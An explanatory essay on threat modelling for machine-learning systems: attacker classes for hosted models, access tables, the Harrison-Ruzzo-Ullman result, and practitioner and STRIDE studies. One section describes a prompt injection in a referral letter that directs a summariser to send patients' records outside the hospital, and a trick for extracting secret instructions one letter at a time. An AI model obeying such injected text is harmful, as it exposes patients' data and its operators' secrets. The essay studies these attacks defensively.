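Zhou and colleagues' review of hosted language models, completed in November 2026, puts these attackers into a single system, with five trust boundaries and six classes of attacker that can cross them. The boundaries lie between the user and the service, between customers who share the provider's machines, between different sources of text in the model's input, between the customer and the provider, and between the provider and its suppliers.

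| Attacker | Access | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| User with query access | submits text and reads answers | user and service, sources of text |
| Fine-tuning customer | uploads training records | user and service |
| Author of outside content | writes web pages, files or emails that the model reads | sources of text |
| Side-channel observer | measures response times or the sizes of encrypted messages | between customers, user and service |
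| Provider or reseller | reads prompts and answers, and chooses which model runs | customer and provider |
| Supplier | controls training data, pretrained models or software | provider and supplier |

An observer with no access to the data or model can still learn something through side channels. Providers often cache the computation for the start of a prompt so that later prompts with the same opening get faster responses. If customers share the cache, one can guess an opening and time the reply to infer whether another has sent it. A 2024 audit found this caching at eight of 17 providers, and seven of those eight shared the cache between users. In a different attack, researchers reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses from the sizes of encrypted messages.

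The review covers 120 studies: 52 on attacks, 18 measurement studies and 50 on defences. Users with query access appear in 65 of them, fine-tuning customers in three and suppliers in five. The review therefore has much more evidence about attacks by M's doctors, who can query the model, than about attacks by M itself, which is L's fine-tuning customer.

Ten of the defences use cryptography or protected hardware to guard against the provider, and customers can't adopt any of them on their own. Eight are protocols that run a model on hidden inputs, one produces a mathematical proof that the model ran correctly, and one is a GPU with an enclave. Each changes how the model runs, which only the provider can do. M could ask L to offer an enclave, but couldn't install one. Speed is another obstacle. One protocol needed about five minutes per token on a model with 7 billion weights, so a 100-token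 summary would take more than eight hours.

Customers can use six of the 20 defences against providers without help. Five alter the prompt or keep the sensitive parts of a task on a local model. These hide names better than they hide meaning, so a note about a rare disease could still identify a patient. The sixth is a statistical test that compares a service's answers with answers from the original weights, and M can't use it on L's model.

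The review's figures depend on which studies it included and how the researchers classified them. A second researcher checked 30 of the 120 classifications, and the two agreed least on whether a customer could deploy a defence and how thoroughly its developers had tested it. The finding about the ten defences is fairly reliable because nobody outside L can change how L runs its model, but it applies only to customers who use a hosted model. M could remove L's access to the notes by running an open model on its own machines, although that model might write worse summaries.

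### A deployed model as a possible attacker

M's summariser would be more useful if it could look up patient records and send messages. Suppose M gives it access to every record at hospital A. A doctor asks it to summarise a referral letter from outside the hospital, and the letter contains a hidden instruction to send ten other patients' records to an outside address.

The model might follow the letter's instruction, just as M's AI agent might follow one in a patient record. Whoever wrote the letter could then use any permission M has given the model, even without a hospital account. nccdavid therefore argues that designers should treat a language model as a potential attacker and not give it access to anything they would withhold from an attacker. This matters most for models that handle untrusted text.

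Hiding the model's answers from an attacker may not keep its instructions secret. In one of nccdavid's examples, a system shows users only whether their joke is funny. A user can submit a "joke" that instructs the model to answer "funny" if its secret instructions begin with a letter from A to M. Five such questions can identify which of the 26 letters comes first, and the user can then repeat the process for the next letter.

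Developers have tried training models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or adding filters that detect them. Later evidence supports nccdavid's view that such measures can't be the main protection. Zhou and colleagues describe a study whose attacks defeated all twelve defences it tested, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

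But if M applied the rule literally, the summariser could not read the confidential records it is meant to summarise. M could instead make the model's permissions depend on the request. When a doctor asks about one patient, ordinary software would check that the doctor may see the record and give the model only that record. The author of the letter could then reach at most one patient's record, and would still need a way to get it out of the hospital. M should therefore not let the model send messages while it is handling text from outside.

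A design called CaMeL separates the work further. One model plans the task from the doctor's request without seeing the letter, and another reads the letter but can't choose which tools to use. The letter can still make the summary inaccurate, but it can't add a step that sends records elsewhere. This makes the system less flexible. A doctor could no longer ask it to order whatever tests the letter recommends, because the letter's contents would then determine what the system does next.

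## Is defining access the first and hardest step?

Marchal and colleagues identify "three challenging steps" of threat modelling, which they carry out for each way of training and deploying a model.

1. Define which parties have access to which assets, given the architecture.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities that the architecture exposes.
3. Present attacks that could exploit them, and discuss how effective and how likely each one is.

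Access comes first in this list, but Marchal and colleagues don't call it the hardest step, and other passages suggest they consider it one of the easier ones. They write that existing methods suit the initial steps, such as describing the system and the parties that interact with it, because these need only high-level knowledge of the machine learning system and conventional security expertise. They say challenges appear when the analyst looks for vulnerabilities. Just before the list, they describe the challenging steps as identifying vulnerabilities and the ways to exploit them, and they don't mention access.

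The passages are compatible if listing the parties is easy and working out what each can do is hard. Any security engineer could list the eight machines in company M's training pipeline, but would have to know how a pipeline calculates the loss to see that the last machine receives the labels. Marchal and colleagues had trouble with this too, and gave two incompatible accounts of which machines can read the training data.

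### Why access comes first

Every attack needs some kind of access or knowledge. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists what the best-studied attacks require. Poisoning requires the ability to alter training records or labels, membership inference requires query access, and attribute inference, which works out properties of the training data, requires the weights.

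Let Acc(*p*) be the set of things that party *p* can do, and Req(*a*) the set that attack *a* requires. Then *p* can carry out *a* only if

Req(*a*) ⊆ Acc(*p*)

If the analyst leaves one permission out of Acc(*p*), every attack by *p* that needs it seems impossible. Suppose M omits the labelling firm's permission to write labels. M would then also leave out the risk that the firm hides pneumonia cases, plants a backdoor or makes the model less accurate for one hospital's patients.

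An analyst who has never heard of backdoors will overlook them for every party, even with a perfect access table. Overlooking an attack could do more or less damage than overlooking a permission, depending on how many parties could carry out the attack and how many attacks need the permission.

A wrong assumption can have the same effect as a missing permission. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one system and found that analysts used them mainly to exclude threats from further study. If M assumed that outsiders could not reach its storage platform, it would skip every attack that starts there, even though one forgotten password could make the assumption false.

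### Starting from attackers or known attacks

Some methods start with something other than access. RAND's security levels start with the attacker, and the five-step process in Sharif's (2023) *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* starts with assets, followed by the attack surface and the attacker. An analyst could also start from a list of known problems. *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reviews such a list from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which links 78 risks to nine components of a typical system.

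A list like this can reveal access that nobody had thought of. An entry about tampering with raw data might prompt M to ask who could alter a scan before the hospital stores it. But M would still have to work out who could exploit each of the 78 risks, and would end up filling in the access table one risk at a time.

An analyst who doesn't first check who has access may spend time on attacks that nobody could attempt. In a survey of practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, where the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate a misleading input. The figure was 34.6% for black-box evasion, which doesn't require the weights. Research on poisoning also tends to assume a powerful attacker. Grosse and colleagues used 16 papers from a survey of poisoning research, and in all of them the attacker altered at least 10% of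 the training data.

The order of steps in threat modelling can affect which threats a team finds. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who considered it last. The group that considered risk last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Productivity was the same. The study varied only when people thought about risk, so it doesn't show whether they should define access first.

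Defining access comes first because the analyst needs to know who has access to decide whether an attack is possible, but the first version of the access table doesn't have to be complete. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes four teams of students who wrote access rules for a digital publishing system and then analysed it with STRIDE. The original rules never mentioned deleting information and barely covered services. After the analysis, the teams also covered services and added safeguards in case someone got around the rules. The researchers treat this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams, but it suggests that looking for threats helps people correct their access tables.

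### Suppliers and changes of ownership

An access table is hard to complete, partly because access can be indirect. An entry of "none" may be wrong if a party can learn about the records from gradients or predictions. A developer may also be unable to trace every supplier with access. M can ask its labelling firm who handles the scans, but the firm may not know which of its own software suppliers could reach them, as the breach at Mercor showed. Most developers depend on outsiders. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 88.8% of respondents used open-source code and 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties.

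Access also changes over time. Employees leave, AI agents receive new permissions and hospitals replace their record systems. A change of ownership can give one company the access that two companies had before, although Marchal and colleagues don't list it among the events that call for an updated threat model.

Suppose M downloads a pretrained model from a company that hosts models and fine-tunes it on GPUs inside an enclave. M's access table would have separate rows for the model host, which could alter the starting weights, and the GPU maker, whose signed reports M relies on. If the GPU maker bought the model host, M would have no particular reason to expect misuse, but it could no longer treat the two as independent.

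A purchase could do more damage if the hospitals had split their records into secret shares between cloud providers P and Q. If P bought Q, one company would hold both shares and could recover the records. The protection would disappear even if M's code and the entries in P's and Q's rows stayed the same.

### Can an analyst predict who will gain access?

Parties can also gain access when someone passes a permission on to them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can work out in advance, for every system, all the rights that a party could ever obtain.

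They studied an access matrix and the commands that change it. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, performs a series of basic operations. Langweg lists six of these in his lecture slides: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject (a user or program), and creating or deleting an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. The "safety" problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands could give a particular subject a particular right to an object.

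*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) presents the proof, which uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed set of rules.

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
2. The machine's current state becomes another right, which belongs to the subject under the head.
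3. Each subject "owns" the next one, which records the order of the cells.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command.

Suppose the tape reads A, B, B, and the head is on the second cell in state *q*. The matrix looks like this.

| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | A | own | |
| Subject 2 | | B, *q* | own |
| Subject 3 | | | B |

One of the machine's rules might be: "In state *q*, if the cell contains B, write A, move right and switch to state *p*." The matching command checks that subject 2 has the rights B and *q* over itself and owns subject 3. It then replaces B and *q* with A, and gives subject 3 the right *p* over itself. If the head reaches the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject.

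The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine eventually stops. A procedure that solved every safety problem could therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

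### Systems that escape the result

The imitation needs commands that perform several operations together and an unlimited supply of new subjects. Harrison and colleagues showed that a procedure does exist for some restricted systems, including those in which each command performs only one operation. With only one operation per command, a command that creates a subject can't also link it to the previous one, which the imitation has to do to extend the tape. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the paper's proof about how difficult this restricted case is, but the general result still stands.

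Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented another restricted system, the "take-grant" model, in the same year. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, the time needed to solve its safety problem grows only in proportion to the size of the system. A party with the "take" right over another can copy the other's rights, and a party with the "grant" right can pass on its own. If every party can act and all cooperate, a party can gain a right only if a chain of take and grant links connects it to one that already has it.

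Suppose M's researcher can take rights from the data engineer's account, and the data engineer can read the patient records. The researcher can then gain access to the records, but a contractor with no chain of links to anyone who can read them cannot. Parties can create new accounts in this model, but a new account starts out linked only to its creator, so it can't connect two groups that were separate. The analyst therefore only has to trace the existing links.

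The general result has little effect on a fixed training pipeline. With five parties, five assets and three kinds of access, M's table has 75 possible permissions. If M has fixed rules for how one permission leads to another, and permissions are never removed, the analyst can apply the rules until nothing changes. Each pass before that point adds at least one permission, so at most 75 passes can change the table. Even if parties could also lose permissions, there would be only 2⁷⁵ possible tables, or about 4 × 10²², so the problem would still be decidable, although checking every table would be impractical.

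The result would be more relevant if M let AI agents create any number of accounts and write their own rules for sharing permissions. M could avoid this by limiting the number of accounts or requiring a person to approve new rules. In most projects, the greater difficulty is finding out what access people and suppliers already have, which Harrison and colleagues' model takes as given.

### What practitioners report about access

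Grosse and colleagues collected 271 responses between April and July 2023 from people who worked directly with AI models or data. About half said their organisation had models in production. Among other questions, the survey asked whether third parties could access the training data, submit inputs to the model, see its outputs or access its weights.

| Access available to third parties | Share of respondents |
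|---|---|
| submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| none | 25.1% |
| submit inputs only | 7.4% |
| everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| everything | 1.8% |
| at least one of the four questions unanswered | 25.1% |

Less common combinations make up the rest. More than half of respondents fall into the first two rows, so many organisations may find it fairly easy to describe what outsiders can access directly.

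Many of the 68 people in the last row may have no answer recorded because they stopped early, since 70 people submitted an incomplete questionnaire. Others may have considered the questions too sensitive or felt that they didn't apply. The row therefore doesn't show that a quarter of practitioners didn't know who had access.

Other survey answers show that looking only at direct permissions can miss people who are able to change the training data. 71.6% of respondents reported that third parties could not access their training data. Of these, at least 42% used some data from public sources, and 10% got more than three quarters of their data that way. If outsiders can edit one of those sources, they can alter the training data without access to the company's copy. Grosse and colleagues did not know what checks the companies applied to public data, so the survey doesn't show how many companies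 could be poisoned this way.

The researchers also found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of security and the access their organisations gave to data or models. They suggest that the business model, application or industry might matter more. An analyst may therefore need to ask the sales or product team why a customer has a particular permission.

The survey relied on respondents' reports of the channels they knew about, and it doesn't cover changes since 2023. It also didn't compare their answers with the organisations' actual systems, so it can't show how often practitioners are wrong about access.

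### How many threats analysts miss

Scandariato and colleagues directly measured the mistakes of 57 master's students who analysed the publishing system with STRIDE over three years. The researchers calculated precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of their expected threats that a team found.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
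| Login and access controls | none | added by the teams |
| Average size of diagram | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Difficulty of drawing the diagram | easy | hard |
| Difficulty of finding threats | normal | easy |

The student teams were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed about two thirds of the total. In the first two years, one team found 53 of 55 threats while another found 8 of 60. The questionnaires and later discussions suggested that students didn't realise how much they had missed, so an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to whether a threat model is complete.

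All the diagrams from the first two years were correct, but the students had few questions about access to answer because the researchers had told them to assume that the system had no login checks, access controls or encryption on its connections. The correct diagrams are therefore weak evidence that describing a system is easy and finding threats is hard.

Drawing the diagram became hard in the third year, after the teams added access controls. That fits the view that access is difficult to define, but the diagrams were also more than three times as large, and there were only four teams. It is therefore unclear how much of the difficulty came from access controls and how much from size.

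Recall also depends on the list of threats the researchers checked answers against. They took the list from an established STRIDE catalogue, so students who missed a threat outside it did not lower their recall. Machine learning has a shorter history of documented attacks, so a team that found every threat in a catalogue might still miss an important one.

### The case that vulnerabilities are harder

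Marchal and colleagues explain why ordinary security experts have trouble finding vulnerabilities in machine learning systems. Methods such as STRIDE incorporate decades of experience with real attacks on conventional software. Much less documentation exists for machine learning, researchers are still discovering new attacks, and few people understand both security and machine learning.

Finding a vulnerability can be infeasible even when the access is obvious. If P trains a model for M, M knows that P could write the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain models and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell M whether P planted a backdoor. This is a more serious obstacle for M than the undecidability of access, because it can apply to a single finished model in a fixed pipeline.

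M could remove some of P's access instead of trying to find the backdoor. It could train the model itself, or refuse to let P choose the random numbers. Knowing who has access is therefore useful even when nobody can check what they did with it.

Whether access is harder to define than vulnerabilities are to find depends partly on what "access" includes. Marchal and colleagues describe an analyst who doesn't know that a model retains information from its training data, and so misses the risk that the model will leak it. They count this as a failure to identify a vulnerability. In an access table that includes indirect access, the same mistake would lead the analyst to enter "none" instead of "partial read".

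If the table covers only direct access, a team can draw it up first. This can still be difficult when suppliers or old accounts are involved, but it mostly involves asking people and checking systems. If the table also covers indirect access, it is much harder to draw up, and the team can't finish it before studying vulnerabilities. So defining access is most plausibly the first step when it means direct access only, and the hardest when it includes indirect access. A team can record direct access first and add indirect access as it learns about possible attacks.

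### How to compare the steps

Existing experiments mostly compare whole techniques. For example, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of two versions of STRIDE. To find out which step causes more mistakes, researchers would need to know every party's true access to a system and the system's vulnerabilities. They could build such a system with some outdated accounts, a supplier with hidden access and several known vulnerabilities.

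They could then randomly assign teams to receive a correct table of direct access, a catalogue of vulnerabilities, both, or neither. Suppose the system had 60 threats, and teams found an average of 20 with no help, 28 with the table and 44 with the catalogue. Not knowing about vulnerabilities would then explain more of the missed threats than mistakes about direct access would. The teams given both would show whether one kind of help made the other more useful.

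Such an experiment would need more participants than Scandariato and colleagues had. In the first two years of their study, the standard deviation of recall between teams was 0.25. With the same variation, researchers would need about 50 teams, or 200 people in teams of four, for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 increase in recall from either kind of help. Testing experienced analysts would be more informative than testing students.

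The researchers should record mistakes about direct and indirect access separately, and trace each missed threat back to its cause. Counting only the wrong entries would be misleading, since one missing permission might cause people to miss ten threats and another none. They should also measure time and perceived difficulty separately from errors, because people can find a step easy and still do it badly.

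Teams might also do well on a new system but fail to update their threat models later. To test this, the researchers could change the system a few months later without changing its code, for example by giving two suppliers the same owner, and count how many teams revised their tables.
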